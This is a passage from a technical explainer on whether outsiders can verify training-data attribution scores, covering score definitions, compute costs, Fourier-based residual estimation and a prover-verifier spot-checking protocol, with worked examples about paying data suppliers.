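# Can outsiders trust data-attribution scores they cannot recompute?

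## What attribution scores are and why outsiders cannot recompute them

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. They give each training example, or each contributor's data, a number called an attribution score. Each score refers to one chosen behaviour, such as the model's answer to a particular question or its error rate on a group of patients. Developers use the scores to find mislabelled examples and to decide what to train on.

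People outside the company have a stake in the scores too. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) starts with two examples. In the first, a developer pays the people or firms that supply training data in proportion to their data's influence on the model. A contributor wants the scores to be accurate overall, but she also wants her score to be higher than that of anyone whose data mattered less. In the second, a doctor uses a model to suggest diagnoses and wants to check a suggestion by seeing which training cases influenced it. The contributor and the doctor both depend on scores computed by someone with far more hardware than they have.

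Whoever computes the scores may also have a reason to cheat. *ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical consortium of hospitals that sells de-identified patient records to a drug company for $1 million. A marketplace operator splits the money according to scores and earns a fee on each sale. The operator could quietly move 5% of the payout from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital would see only a smaller payment and could not work out the correct one. A regulator can read the published scores but may not look at the patient records behind them, and the buyer has no standing to audit how the sellers divide the money.

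### What a score measures

A list x = (x₁, …, x_N) represents a subset of a training set of N points, where xᵢ is 1 if the subset contains point i and −1 if it does not. The output function f takes this list and returns the behaviour of a model trained only on that subset, which can be any number measured from the model, such as the probability it gives to a certain diagnosis. Evaluating f once requires training a model from scratch, so the retraining is the natural unit for measuring computation. Training also involves chance (the starting parameters, the order of the data), so Karchmer and colleagues fix the random seed to make f return the same number every time.

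There are 2^N subsets, far too many to try. Attribution methods therefore replace f with a much simpler function, a weighted sum:

g(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N

The weights a₁ to a_N are the attribution scores. The constant a₀ only sets the general level, and one can drop it by measuring f from its average. We judge a set of scores by how closely the prediction g(x) matches the true outcome f(x). The mean squared error is the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over random subsets that include each point independently with a fixed probability p. The optimal scores minimize this error.

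In a made-up example, a diagnostic model learns from three patient records, and f is the probability, in percent, that it gives to the correct diagnosis for a new patient. With no records, f is 10%. Records 1 and 2 describe nearly the same case, so either one adds 40 points, and both together also add 40. Record 3 adds 20 points regardless of which other records are included.

| Records in the training set | f | Prediction g | Error f − g |
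|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| 1 and 2 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 1 and 3 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| 2 and 3 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 70 | 80 | −10 |

Let p be one half, so that all eight subsets are equally likely. The four subsets with record 1 have outcomes 50, 50, 70 and 70, which average 60. The four without it have outcomes 10, 50, 30 and 70, which average 40. The optimal score of record 1 is half the difference, 10, because x₁ increases by 2 when it goes from −1 to 1. The same calculation gives 10 each for records 2 and 3. The constant is the overall average, 50, so the predictor is g(x) = 50 + 10(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which gives the third column of the table.

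Every prediction misses by 10 points, so the mean squared error is 100, the lowest possible for any choice of scores. The misses come from the overlap between records 1 and 2, which a sum of separate scores cannot represent. The error that remains with the optimal scores is called the residual.

The definition of a score can change how much each supplier is paid. Leave-one-out, a simpler definition, scores a record by how much the model's performance changes when that record alone is removed from the full training set. Removing either record 1 or record 2 alone leaves the model at 70%, so both score zero. A developer who paid by leave-one-out would give all the money to the supplier of record 3, even though removing records 1 and 2 together drops the model from 70% to 30%. Under the optimal scores, each supplier would get a third.

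### How developers compute the scores

The most direct approach is to sample many random subsets, train a model on each, and fit the weighted sum to the results by regression. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) named this method in *Datamodels*. They used the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most scores to exactly zero, because they expected any one prediction to depend on few training examples. They used the same models for every test image, since each model can classify all of them. On new random subsets, the predicted and actual average outputs had a correlation above 0.99. The scores were also useful for subsets very different from the random ones. For half the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the scores identified a set of fewer than 200 training images, out of 50,000, whose removal made models misclassify the test image.

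Empirical influence, the other main retraining method, compares the average outcome over sampled subsets that contain a point with the average over those that do not. This is the calculation above for record 1, but on a sample of subsets instead of all eight. Karchmer and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Nikunj Saunshi and co-workers that empirical influence and datamodels are essentially equivalent in theory. In practice, the two methods can differ in accuracy, partly because of refinements such as the lasso.

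Influence functions avoid retraining. They start from the finished model and use calculus to estimate how its behaviour would shift if one training example counted for slightly less. The formula, as Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, write it, is

change in behaviour when example i is left out ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on example i, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and q is the corresponding gradient for the behaviour of interest. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. An example scores high when its gradient lines up with q after correcting for curvature. If the loss is shaped like a single bowl and training has reached the bottom, the formula closely approximates leave-one-out retraining. Neural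 network losses do not have that shape, so Dai and colleagues interpret the result as the model's sensitivity to giving an example more weight, rather than as a direct forecast of retraining without it. Computing H exactly is also impractical because it has one row and one column per parameter. For their 67-million-parameter model, it would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC.

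The Shapley value comes from game theory, and proposals for paying data suppliers tend to favour it. It is a contributor's average marginal gain over all possible groups of the other contributors:

φᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

The factorials come from averaging over every order in which the contributors could join the training set one at a time. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average rise in f when contributor i joins. In the example, record 1 adds 40 points if it joins before record 2 and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 20. Record 2 also gets 20, and record 3 always adds 20. The three values sum to 60, the gain from having no records (10%) to having all of them (70%). The Shapley value is the only division that meets four fairness conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the whole gain. In this example,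 the Shapley value and the optimal scores both give each record a third, but the two definitions can produce different splits when three or more records interact. Data marketplaces usually measure f as accuracy on a validation set, which is a group of examples the developer keeps out of training.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson* that computing an exact Shapley value requires retraining the model on every subset of the training data. For thirty data points, that would mean more than a billion retrainings.

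### What the computation costs

The figures usually quoted for retraining methods are a few years old. In 2022 Ilyas and colleagues trained 3.15 million small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and close to four million networks in total, including those trained on a second dataset of satellite images. This was feasible because the networks were tiny. Training one on half the data took 17 seconds on a single A100, then a leading data-centre chip, and a machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 a day. If training time scales with the amount of data, all the CIFAR-10 networks together would have taken roughly 8,500 chip-hours. Two years later Kristian Georgiev and colleagues used datamodels for machine unlearning, making a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Karchmer and colleagues describe that as a less stringent task, but it still took over 10,000 trained models.

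Retraining takes far more compute for language models. Dai and colleagues trained a 67-million-parameter model on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences to find out which sentences help it learn grammar. A single training run took a median of 23 hours on an H100, a newer and faster chip than the A100. At that rate, 10,000 retrainings would take 230,000 H100-hours and three million would take about 70 million, for a model roughly a thousandth the size of a 70-billion-parameter one. They instead computed their scores with influence functions, which took only 190 hours on an L40S, a less powerful chip. But to show that the scores were meaningful, they had to remove high-scoring sentences and retrain, and the 275 models in the study took about 5,700 H100-hours, far more compute than the scoring. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) kept most of its retraining checks to models of at most 160 million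 parameters because retraining takes so much compute.

For large models, then, published attribution is gradient-based. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* covers a model of 8 billion parameters and a dataset of a billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) scored 3.8 million examples for Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model. In January 2026 they believed it was the largest model anyone had performed attribution on. Preparing the gradients took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 chips, or up to 400 chip-hours. Scoring all the examples against a batch of 1,000 questions then took 4 to 14 minutes, depending on how heavily they compressed the gradients. In September, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported runs on models of up to 110 billion parameters using four H200s, but these were speed tests that each scored only 512 training sequences.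 Comparing methods takes a lot of computation even on a modest scale. The benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) took 2,426 chip-hours over 843 jobs, and the jobs that included EK-FAC used a third of that time.

A university group or a regulator could afford four hundred chip-hours, though the doctor or the single contributor could not. However, the *LoRIF* run covered only fine-tuning, the comparatively small round of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and it cut each example to 512 tokens. It processed under 2 billion tokens in all, while pretraining corpora can run to trillions. Li and colleagues warn that, because developers pass over most data only once or a few times, computing one round of gradients for the full training set can take about as much computation as the training did. The formulas in *Small-to-Large Generalization*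 (2025) support this. Computing the gradients takes 6pD arithmetic operations for a model with p parameters and D training tokens, which is also the usual estimate for a training pass. Even researchers with full access limit how much they score. *Under the Influence* (2026), which studied models of GPT-2 size, scored a sample of 5 million sentences in its linguistic experiments because the whole corpus would have required too much computation.

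### What an outsider lacks besides computing power

More hardware alone would not let outsiders recompute the scores. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) sets out what attribution requires, and the developer holds most of it: the training data, the model's design and settings, the training procedure and the finished model.

An outsider without the training data can do very little to check an attribution score. A score compares one example's contribution with those of all the others, and a contributor normally holds only her own. Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has the full dataset, because without it the task as they define it cannot be done, and the only question left is whether a given example was in the training set at all. They hope that transparency law will help, and mention the European Union's AI Act,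 which asks providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data, but a summary is not enough to retrain a model. In the hospital case the law makes access harder, because privacy rules keep the regulator from seeing the records.

An outsider may have the training data but lack the rest of the training run, meaning the model's design and settings, the random seed, the order of the data and the copies of the model (checkpoints) saved during training. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet commonly disclose little of this. One response is to train a stand-in on the same data and compute scores from that. Zhang and colleagues tried this with several small models. They compared the stand-in's scores with the results of retraining the real target on 50 random subsets, using a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement in order and 0 means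 none. For an image classifier called ResNet-9, a stand-in of identical design reached 0.32. One from the same family with a quarter of the parameters reached 0.28, but ResNet-18, a larger relative with a different layout, reached only 0.10. Training the stand-in to imitate the target's outputs made little difference. It seems that an outsider who knows the family of design can guess the size wrong and still get usable scores. However, these experiments used only about 5,000 training examples each, and even a stand-in of identical design gave a modest correlation.

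Open-weight models, whose finished parameters anyone can download, solve only part of this. Quirke and colleagues note that some attribution methods need checkpoints from the middle of training, but only the final checkpoint is available for models such as Llama and Qwen. Relying on the final checkpoint can make scores much less accurate. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and compared four methods with the results of 400 retrainings. MAGIC, which works backwards through the entire training run, had a rank correlation of 0.98, while EK-FAC, which needs only the final model, had 0.26. So an outsider with ample hardware and a full copy of the data might still get much less accurate scores than the developer could, and could not tell from a disagreement between the two sets whether the developer was honest.

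### Provers and verifiers

Outsiders who cannot recompute the scores might still be able to check them. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check, however long it took to fill in. Computer scientists study such situations as a game between a prover and a verifier, and Karchmer and colleagues apply these terms to attribution. The prover, usually the developer, has the resources to compute the scores but may be dishonest. The verifier is an outsider with little computing power who wants to know whether to believe the scores. Unlike a completed sudoku, a list of scores cannot be checked just by reading it.

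The simplest proposal is for the verifier to retrain a few models on random subsets of the training data and check how well the scores predict the results. Karchmer and colleagues would have the prover do most of the retraining, while the verifier repeats a secret random sample of it. Wang and colleagues propose a cryptographic proof that the operator ran the agreed calculation, without revealing the data. Others hope to reduce the computation enough that outsiders can compute the scores themselves. Some would rely on contracts, auditors with access to the developer's systems, and records made during training.

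These views differ on three questions. The first is whether checking the scores as a whole protects any single contributor. The second is whether anyone can trust the data, model and validation set used to calculate the scores. The third is whether there is a stable true score to check against, since different attribution methods produce different scores.

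## Testing scores by retraining a small number of models

Karchmer and colleagues argue that an outsider should test how well the scores predict the model's behaviour, whatever method the prover used to compute them. A prover can carry out an agreed calculation correctly and still produce poor scores, for example because it trained its models on unrepresentative subsets or took trained models from an unreliable source. Testing the scores would catch such problems as well as deliberate fraud. Karchmer and colleagues presented their method at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They supported it with mathematical proofs and ran no experiments.

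### Why measuring the prediction error is not enough

The obvious test follows from the definition of a score. The verifier draws m random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and compares the outcomes with the predictions:

estimated error = (1/m) · Σ (f(x) − g(x))²

The precision of this estimate depends on the number of retrainings, m, and not on the number of training points, N, much as a poll's precision depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. Halving the uncertainty of an average takes four times as many samples, so the number of retrainings needed for an estimate accurate to within ε is proportional to 1/ε². If the squared errors lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average) shows that about 740 retrainings are enough to estimate their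 average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

Suppose the verifier finds an error of 0.22. If the data points interact strongly, that may be the lowest error that any scores could achieve. But if other scores would have reached 0.022, the prover's error is ten times larger than it needs to be. The verifier could set a maximum acceptable error in advance, but would not know what maximum to choose.

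Karchmer and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. A developer who pays contributors a fixed price per unit of score could compute the optimal scores and then halve them all. The error would rise, but the developer would save half the money. A developer who wants to favour some contributors could add a small amount to each of their scores, which might raise the error only slightly. If the developer instead divides a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, halving them all leaves every share unchanged, so only favouring some contributors would benefit the developer.

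In the example of the three patient records, the optimal scores are 10 each. The two cheats change the error as follows:

| Scores of records 1, 2 and 3 | Mean squared error | Error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 (optimal) | 100 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 (all halved) | 175 | 75 |
| 10, 10, 15 (record 3 favoured) | 125 | 25 |

The plain check gives the verifier only the middle column. An error of about 125 could come from the favouring cheat or from honest scores on slightly different data. If records 1 and 2 added 45 points instead of 40, even the optimal scores would have an error of about 127.

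### The error gap

Karchmer and colleagues therefore want the verifier to check the last column, which they call the error gap. For claimed scores a′ and optimal scores a*, it is

gap(a′) = mse(a′) − mse(a*)

where mse is the mean squared error over random subsets. The gap is never negative, and the verifier accepts the scores if it is at most the tolerance ε.

A checking procedure must meet two conditions, each of which may fail with a small probability of at most δ. Completeness means that if the prover is honest, the verifier accepts and ends up with scores whose gap is at most ε. Soundness means that no prover, even one with unlimited computing power, can get the verifier to accept scores with a gap larger than ε. Karchmer and colleagues also require that the verifier's number of retrainings not grow with N. They adapted these conditions from PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification,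 which Shafi Goldwasser and co-workers introduced in 2021. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes the general setting of PAC verification as one in which a computationally weak verifier wants to learn from data with help from a powerful but untrusted prover.

One of the two quantities in the definition is the error of the optimal scores. The verifier doesn't have enough compute to find those scores, but it can estimate their error, which is a single number, without them.

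### Splitting the behaviour into parts

Any output function f can be written in exactly one way as a constant, plus a term for each data point, plus a term for each pair, each triple, and so on:

f(x) = c₀ + Σ cᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

Mathematicians call this the Fourier expansion of f. For the three patient records it is short:

f(x) = 50 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ + 10x₃ − 10x₁x₂

With no records, every xᵢ is −1, and the formula gives 50 − 30 − 10 = 10, as it should. The last term comes from the overlap between records 1 and 2. It adds 10 points when the training set contains exactly one of them and subtracts 10 when the set contains both or neither.

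If each point is in the training set half the time, any two different terms are uncorrelated, because their product is positive as often as it is negative. The average of f² is then the sum of the squared coefficients. Grouping the squared coefficients by the number of points in each term gives the Fourier weights. B₀ is the square of the constant, B₁ is the sum of the squared single-point coefficients, B₂ is the same sum for pairs, and so on. In the example, B₀ is 2,500, B₁ is 300 and B₂ is 100. They add up to 2,900, which is also the average of the eight squared outcomes.

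The same rule gives the error of any predictor g(x) = a₀ + Σ aᵢxᵢ:

mse = (c₀ − a₀)² + Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ)² + B₂ + B₃ + …

The choice of scores affects only the first two parts. Both are zero when the scores equal the single-point coefficients, so these coefficients are the optimal scores. The remaining part, the total weight of the interactions (B≥2), is the residual. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved this relation in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. The gap is therefore the sum of the squared differences between the claimed and optimal scores, plus any error in the constant. In the example, halving the three scores changes each by 5, so the gap is 3 × 25 = 75. Because the gap is a total over all the scores, it alone cannot show how far off any single contributor's score is.

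When each point is included with some other probability p, the same algebra works after replacing xᵢ with (xᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ = 2p − 1 is the mean of xᵢ and σ² = 4p(1 − p) is its variance.

Karchmer and colleagues write the predictor as a weighted sum without the constant a₀, but B≥2 is the smallest possible error only for predictors that have a constant. Without one, the best achievable error in the example would be 2,600, and a verifier who compared that error with a residual of 100 would reject even the optimal scores. Including a₀ solves the problem, as does measuring f from its average.

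### Estimating the residual without the optimal scores

The residual is the average of f² minus B₀ and B₁. The average of f² is easy to estimate by retraining on random subsets, and so is B₀, the square of the average of f. B₁ is harder because it is the sum of the squares of N scores, and estimating the scores one by one would take a number of retrainings that grows with N. Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the sum without estimating each score, using pairs of subsets that partly resemble each other.

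*Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) describes how to generate such a pair. The first subset, x, is random. To form the second, x′, each data point keeps its entry in x with probability ρ, a number between 0 and 1, and is otherwise included or excluded afresh at random. The two subsets are identical when ρ = 1 and independent when ρ = 0.

The verifier trains one model on x and another on x′ and multiplies the outcomes. For example, if x contains records 1 and 3 and x′ contains only record 1, the outcomes are 70 and 50, and their product is 3,500. The average of this product over many pairs is called the noise stability of f, written h(ρ).

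Noise stability separates single-point effects from interactions because the two fade at different rates as the subsets become less alike. With probability ρ, an entry xᵢ and its partner x′ᵢ are the same by construction, so their product is 1. Otherwise they are unrelated and the product averages zero. Overall the average is ρ. For an interaction between two points, both entries have to survive, so the average is ρ². For three points it is ρ³. This makes h a polynomial whose coefficients are the Fourier weights:

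h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

For small ρ, the terms from ρ³ onwards are tiny. That leaves three unknowns, B₀, B₁ and B₂, so it is enough to measure h at three places: 0, ρ and 2ρ. Solving for B₁ gives

B₁ ≈ [4h(ρ) − 3h(0) − h(2ρ)] / 2ρ

In the example, h(ρ) = 2,500 + 300ρ + 100ρ². With ρ = 0.2, a verifier with unlimited samples would measure:

| Likeness of the two subsets | Noise stability h |
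|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 2,564 |
| 0.4 | 2,636 |
| 1 | 2,900 |

The formula gives B₁ = (10,256 − 7,500 − 2,636) / 0.4 = 300. The last row is the average of f², so the residual is 2,900 − 2,500 − 300 = 100. This is the correct residual, and the verifier found it without computing any record's score. Saunshi and colleagues fit by least squares and do not allow negative weights, which changes the result only when sampling noise would push a weight below zero.

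Two kinds of error affect the estimate. One comes from interactions among three or more points, which the fit ignores. If f also contained a three-way term 5x₁x₂x₃, the true residual would be 125, but the procedure would return 127. This bias shrinks with the square of ρ. The other error is sampling noise, which gets worse as ρ shrinks because the formula multiplies h(ρ) by 4 and divides by 2ρ. At ρ = 0.2, an error of 1 in the verifier's estimate of h(ρ) changes the estimated residual by 10.

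Subtracting a rough average from f before multiplying helps, because most of each product in the example comes from the constant of 50, which adds noise but no information about interactions. Estimating h to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 pairs if the products have a standard deviation of 1, but about 100 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

The balance between the two errors determines the cost. The proof bounds the total error by a constant times

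γ/ρ + B≥3·ρ²

where γ is the sampling error in h and B≥3 is the weight of interactions among three or more points. If the verifier sets ρ to about √ε, the second term is about ε. For the first term to be that small too, γ has to be about ε√ε. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of retrainings, so this takes about 1/ε³ of them. The size of the dataset does not enter, because the verifier estimates a handful of averages whatever the number of scores.

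### How large the residual is in real networks

The residual is best compared with the variance of f, which measures how much the outcome depends on the choice of training data. Comparing it with the average of f² makes any fit look closer than it is, because that average includes the constant term, which can be predicted without training data scores. In the patient-records example, the residual is 3% of the average of f² but 25% of the variance.

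In some experiments, interactions account for most of the variance. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, divided the training data for a small arithmetic task into 24 groups and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on each of many random combinations of groups. A linear predictor fitted to 1,024 combinations left 67% of the variance unexplained on new ones, even with a correction for the number of groups included. A predictor that could represent interactions left 7% unexplained. The linear predictor had a couple of dozen weights to fit, so little of its error can come from a shortage of data.

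Heidari and colleagues designed that task to have strong interactions. The model has to perform a chain of additions, and two of the steps appear only in the optional data, each in three interchangeable groups. A group is useless if another group already supplies its step or if the other step is missing. If the model succeeded exactly when both steps were covered, this design alone would make interactions 60% of the variance, close to what they measured. The residual estimation should still work for such a function. Interactions among three or more groups account for about 19% of the variance in this idealized case, but at ρ = 0.2 ignoring them would shift the estimated residual by only 1.4% of the variance.

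On more ordinary tasks the results are mixed. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open-weight language model, on combinations of ten small groups of documents about sport and music. The linear predictor left 42% of the variance unexplained, and their best interaction-aware predictor left 27%. They had outcomes for only 88 combinations, so part of both figures is fitting error. They could try every combination for a simple news classifier with ten data groups. In that test, a linear predictor fitted to half of the combinations left 48% unexplained, and an interaction-aware one left 1%. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026), linear predictors had more than four times the error of a more flexible kind on CIFAR-10 and about three times the error on modular arithmetic.

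Heidari and colleagues scored groups of data, which may well interact more strongly than single examples do. But a group is often the natural unit for payment, since a supplier usually delivers many examples at once. The size of the residual evidently depends on the task, so the verifier has to measure it for each model and behaviour.

### The complete check and its cost

With both estimates available, a verifier can check scores without any further help from the prover:

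1. The prover computes the scores and sends them to the verifier.
2. The verifier retrains on about 1/ε² random subsets and estimates the error of the claimed scores.
3. The verifier retrains on about 1/ε³ subsets, in correlated pairs, and estimates the residual.
4. The verifier accepts if the first estimate exceeds the second by no more than a set margin.

Suppose, as in Karchmer and colleagues' detailed proof, that both estimates are accurate to within ε/4 and the margin is ε/2. Optimal scores then always pass, because the two estimates can differ by at most ε/2. Scores with a gap above ε always fail. For the patient records, let the tolerance ε be 20. The verifier's estimate of the residual is then between 95 and 105, so the pass mark is at most 115. The estimated error is at least 120 for the scores that favour record 3 and at least 170 for the halved scores, so the verifier rejects both.

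Scores with a gap between zero and ε may pass or fail, which matters for honest provers who use approximations. Karchmer and colleagues point out that scores from influence functions may miss the optimal scores by more than ε, and the verifier would then reject scores computed in good faith. Squared error also penalizes scores that rank the data correctly but have the wrong scale, such as the halved scores. Anyone using the check on gradient-based scores would have to rescale them first or set a generous tolerance.

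The verifier also has to treat randomness in training the same way when estimating the error and the residual. Suppose this randomness changes the outcome with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a variance of 25. It adds 25 to the measured error of any scores. If the verifier squares the outcome of a single run, it also adds 25 to the average of f², and so to the estimated residual, and the two cancel. If the verifier instead multiplied the outcomes of two separate runs on the same subset, the noise would still add to the measured error but not to the residual. Honest scores would then seem to have a gap of 25, the same as the scores that favour record 3.

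Estimating the residual takes up most of the retraining. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, studied the same statistical problem outside attribution, and their result offers another route. They showed that one can estimate the error of the best linear predictor from a sample far too small to find that predictor, using only ordinary random samples. For two unrelated subsets x and x′, the average of f(x)·f(x′)·(x₁x′₁ + … + x_N x′_N) equals B₁. Each retrained model can be paired with all the others, so 5,000 models give about 12.5 million products to average. The error after n retrainings is about √(N + n)/n. The table compares the methods for outcomes between −1 and 1, leaving out constant factors:

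| Tolerance ε | Plain error check | Residual from correlated pairs | Residual from random subsets, N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 28,000 |

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, ordinary random subsets need fewer retrainings than correlated pairs once the tolerance falls below about 0.07. But for a billion training examples and a tolerance of 0.1, they would need over 300,000 retrainings, against 1,000 with correlated pairs. Kong and Valiant also cite a proof that methods limited to random samples cannot avoid this growth. Such methods need on the order of √N samples even to tell pure noise from an almost perfect linear relationship. Using correlated pairs keeps the number of retrainings from growing with the size of the dataset.

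The omitted constants are large. Estimating the residual to within ε/4 instead of ε multiplies 1/ε³ by 64. Although the number of retrainings does not depend on N, the compute each one takes usually does. If the table's 8,000 retrainings were enough, the small image classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues would need about 38 hours on one A100 chip, which a university group could easily afford. The 67-million-parameter language model of Dai and colleagues would need 184,000 hours on an H100.

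One set of retrained models can serve many checks, though. If a hospital wants to verify the scores for a thousand diagnoses, the verifier can measure all thousand outcomes on the same models. It needs extra retrainings only to keep the overall chance of a mistake at δ, which requires more certainty about each diagnosis. Karchmer and colleagues show that the number of retrainings grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, going from one diagnosis to a thousand at 95% overall confidence takes about three times as many retrainings.

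The cubic cost led Karchmer and colleagues to their main proposal, in which the developer does most of this retraining.

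## Having the developer retrain and spot-checking the work

In Karchmer and colleagues' main proposal, the developer trains the models for the residual estimate, and the outsider repeats a random sample of the work. The check must give the right answer even if the developer falsifies some of the models.

### The two messages

Both sides start with the training data, the model's design, the training procedure and the output function f. The verifier sends one message and the prover sends one back:

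1. The verifier draws about 1/ε³ random subsets of the training data, in the correlated pairs that the residual estimate needs, and chooses a random seed for each. It sends the prover the whole list.
2. The verifier secretly marks about 1/ε² of the listed subsets, which it will retrain itself. It also draws about 1/ε² fresh subsets that the prover never sees.
3. The prover computes the attribution scores, trains a model on every listed subset with the given seed, and sends back the scores and the models.
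4. The verifier repeats the trainings it marked. If any of its models differs from the prover's, it rejects the scores.
5. If they all match, the verifier evaluates f on the prover's models and estimates the residual.
6. The verifier trains models on the fresh subsets and measures how well the claimed scores predict the outcomes.
7. The verifier accepts the scores if their measured error is at most the estimated residual plus ε/2.

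A dishonest prover wants the residual to look large, because that raises the pass mark. In the example of the three patient records, the true residual is 100, and the scores that favour record 3 have an error of 125. With a tolerance of 20, the pass mark is 110 and these scores fail. If the prover could make the residual look like 120, the pass mark would rise to 130 and the scores would pass.

The verifier chooses the seeds because a prover who could choose them might train several models on the same subset and return whichever made the residual look larger.

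The fresh subsets prevent another kind of cheating. In their outline of the protocol, Karchmer and colleagues have the verifier measure the error on models that the prover returned, but their detailed version and their proof use fresh subsets. With 50,000 training examples and 1,000 listed subsets, the prover chooses 50,000 scores but has only 1,000 outcomes to match, so it can match them all exactly and still raise the scores of its favourite contributors. If the verifier measured the error on the listed subsets, it would find zero error and accept scores that might predict outcomes on new subsets badly.

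### Why false models do not help the prover

Karchmer and colleagues prove that the protocol is complete and sound for any output function whose values stay within a fixed range. The verifier retrains at most a constant times log(1/δ)/ε² models regardless of the dataset's size.

Completeness is easier to show than soundness. If training is exactly repeatable, an honest prover passes every spot check. The final comparison is then the same as in the complete check, so optimal scores pass with high probability.

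The proof of soundness has two cases, depending on whether the number of false models is above or below a constant times 1/ε.

Suppose first that it is above. The prover returned about 1/ε³ models, so at least about an ε² fraction of them are false. If the false fraction is φ, then k spot checks miss every false model with probability (1 − φ)^k. With k around 1/ε², the verifier can expect to find a false model, and suitable constants bring the chance of missing them all below δ/4.

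If fewer than about 1/ε models are false, the spot checks may miss them, but they have little effect. The verifier estimates the residual from averages of products f(x)·f(x′) over about 1/ε³ pairs of models. Each false model changes one product by a limited amount, so together they change an average by at most about ε². To estimate B₁, the part of the behaviour that separate scores can explain, the verifier divides by 2ρ, which is around √ε. The estimated residual therefore changes by about ε^1.5, which is small compared with ε. Bad scores then fail the final comparison, because the verifier measured their error on models it trained itself.

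The proof relies on the prover not knowing which models the verifier will repeat.

### What the verifier saves

The table compares how many times the verifier must retrain with and without the prover's help, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column assumes 23 hours per retraining on an H100 chip, the time Dai and colleagues needed for their 67-million-parameter language model.

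| Tolerance ε | Verifier alone (1/ε³) | With the prover's help (1/ε²) | Reduction | H100-hours with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10-fold | 2,300 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 400 | 20-fold | 9,200 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100-fold | 230,000 |

The missing constants are large. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and half of the returned models go into the average for ρ = 0.32. If one model in 2,000 is false and each false model shifts its product as far as possible, the estimated residual can move by 0.025, a quarter of the tolerance. The verifier needs about 6,000 spot checks to have a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsifies models at that rate. It needs about 3,000 more retrainings to measure the error of the scores to within 0.025, if the squared errors lie between 0 and 1. On equally pessimistic assumptions, the prover would have to train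 at least 250,000 models. The verifier would still do under 4% of the work, but that would be about 9,000 retrainings instead of the 100 in the table.

Real outcomes usually vary much less than this worst case, so the true numbers may be far smaller. Nobody has measured them, since Karchmer and colleagues did not run the protocol on real models.

### Many outcomes at once, and scores for parts of a model

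Karchmer and colleagues extend their theorem to many outcomes at once. As in the complete check, the same retrained models work for all of them, and the exchange still takes two messages.

The mathematics also works when the xᵢ stand for something other than training examples. In component attribution, which Harshay Shah, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry developed in 2024, each xᵢ indicates whether one part of a finished model is switched on. A part might be an attention head, which lets a language model draw on earlier words. The scores measure how much each part contributes to a certain answer. Evaluating f then requires only a forward pass (running the model once on an input), with no training.

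Checking then takes so little compute that the prover's help is hardly necessary. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and inputs of 100 tokens, a million evaluations would take about an hour on one H100. The spot checks require the model's parameters, and an outsider who has those could run the complete check alone or simply compute the scores.

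### Getting two training runs to agree

Two honest parties who train on the same data with the same seed often get different models, but spot checks rely on the models being the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Graphics chips (GPUs) split long sums in different ways, and the tiny differences grow over a training run.

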